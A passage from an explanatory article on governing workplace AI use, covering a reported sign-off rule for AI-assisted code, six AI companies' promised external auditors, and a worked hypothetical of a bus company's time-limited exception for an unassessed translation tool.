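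The story is therefore weak evidence that AI-written code caused the outages, and it shouldn't be taken as proof that a large company found sign-off effective. Neither account gives the number of failures before and after a sign-off rule.

A rule like the one reported would have two weaknesses anyway. A senior engineer on the same team usually has the same deadline, so the approver isn't independent. And if only AI-assisted changes need approval, an engineer can avoid the wait by not mentioning the AI. A rule based on what a change could damage is harder to evade. Under such a rule, any change that could take down the payment system would need a reviewer from outside the team, whether or not AI helped write it.

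### The auditors six companies have promised

AI companies have now promised something closer to independent review. Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The White House announced the deadlines on December 3, under a voluntary accord from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

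The commitment has no results yet because its first deadline hasn't passed. Awkwardly, the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards they might be expected to apply. The companies will also hire their own auditors, which is similar to how NASA's programs bought their own safety services. This arrangement could still work if the auditors publish what they find and a company can't easily dismiss one who objects. By the end of 2027, it should be possible to count how often an auditor or safety team delayed a release, and how often somebody overruled them.

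None of this covers the staff of ordinary employers, who will still need their own way of handling exceptions.

### One exception from request to expiry

A hypothetical bus company publishes diversion notices in four languages. Its approved AI assistant translates badly into two of them, so the customer-service team asks to use a translation tool that nobody has assessed. The full assessment will take until the end of April.

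The notices are public, so the data scores 0. Passengers rely on the notices, the company can correct a mistake only after some people have acted on it, and a colleague who knows the language reads each notice through. Those three answers score 1 each, for a total of 3, so the use can go ahead while someone assesses it.

| Date in 2027 | What the exception register records |
|---|---|
| January 11 | The team's request, with the task, the data, the reason and the names of three users |
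| January 14 | Approval until April 9 by a reviewer from the audit department, who does not report to customer service |
| March 26 | Deadline for the evidence that a renewal would require |
| April 1 | One renewal, until May 7, with a narrower scope |
| April 30 | Result of the full assessment |
| May 7 | The three accounts close automatically |
| May 21 | The reviewer checks what the team uses now |

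The approval sets conditions that somebody can check. The team may translate only public notices. A colleague who knows the language must compare every date, time and stop with the original, and the team must keep the original, the AI's draft and the corrected version. The IT department sets the accounts to close on April 9, so the exception ends even if everyone forgets about it, unlike NASA's waivers, which stayed in force after they were forgotten.

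To get a renewal, the team has to show how many notices it compared in full, which errors it found, how it did on a test with planted errors, and why it still needs the tool. A lack of complaints doesn't count as evidence, because a passenger who waits at the wrong stop may never work out why.

By March 26 the team has translated 96 notices and has complete comparisons on file for 90. Four of the other six date from one snowy week in February, when the routes changed every few hours. The checkers corrected 11 errors before publication. One wrong stop reached passengers, and the company fixed it after two hours. The reviewer also put ten wrong times into drafts that the company held back, and the checkers caught nine of them.

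The reviewer could refuse to renew the exception, since the team did not meet its own condition. But most of the missing comparisons are from days when the team had no time to make them. The Navy's crews in Japan would have said the same about their training. The reviewer renews the exception for four weeks but excludes notices about same-day changes, which will go out in English with a map until somebody can check a translation. A director from another department would have to approve a second renewal and explain in the register why the company has neither approved the tool nor replaced it.

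The assessment on April 30 goes against the tool because the supplier can change the underlying model without telling its customers, so the good test results from March may not hold in June. The approved assistant has had an update, and in a trial on 40 old notices it does as well as the tool in three of the four languages. The team moves those three to the assistant and sends notices in the fourth to a translation agency.

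On May 21 the reviewer checks the network log, finds no connections to the old tool, and then asks the three users. One says she used the free version on her phone because the agency took two days over an urgent notice. She isn't punished for saying so. That afternoon the reviewer opens a new entry in the register, with the agency's delay as the reason and an end date of June 18.
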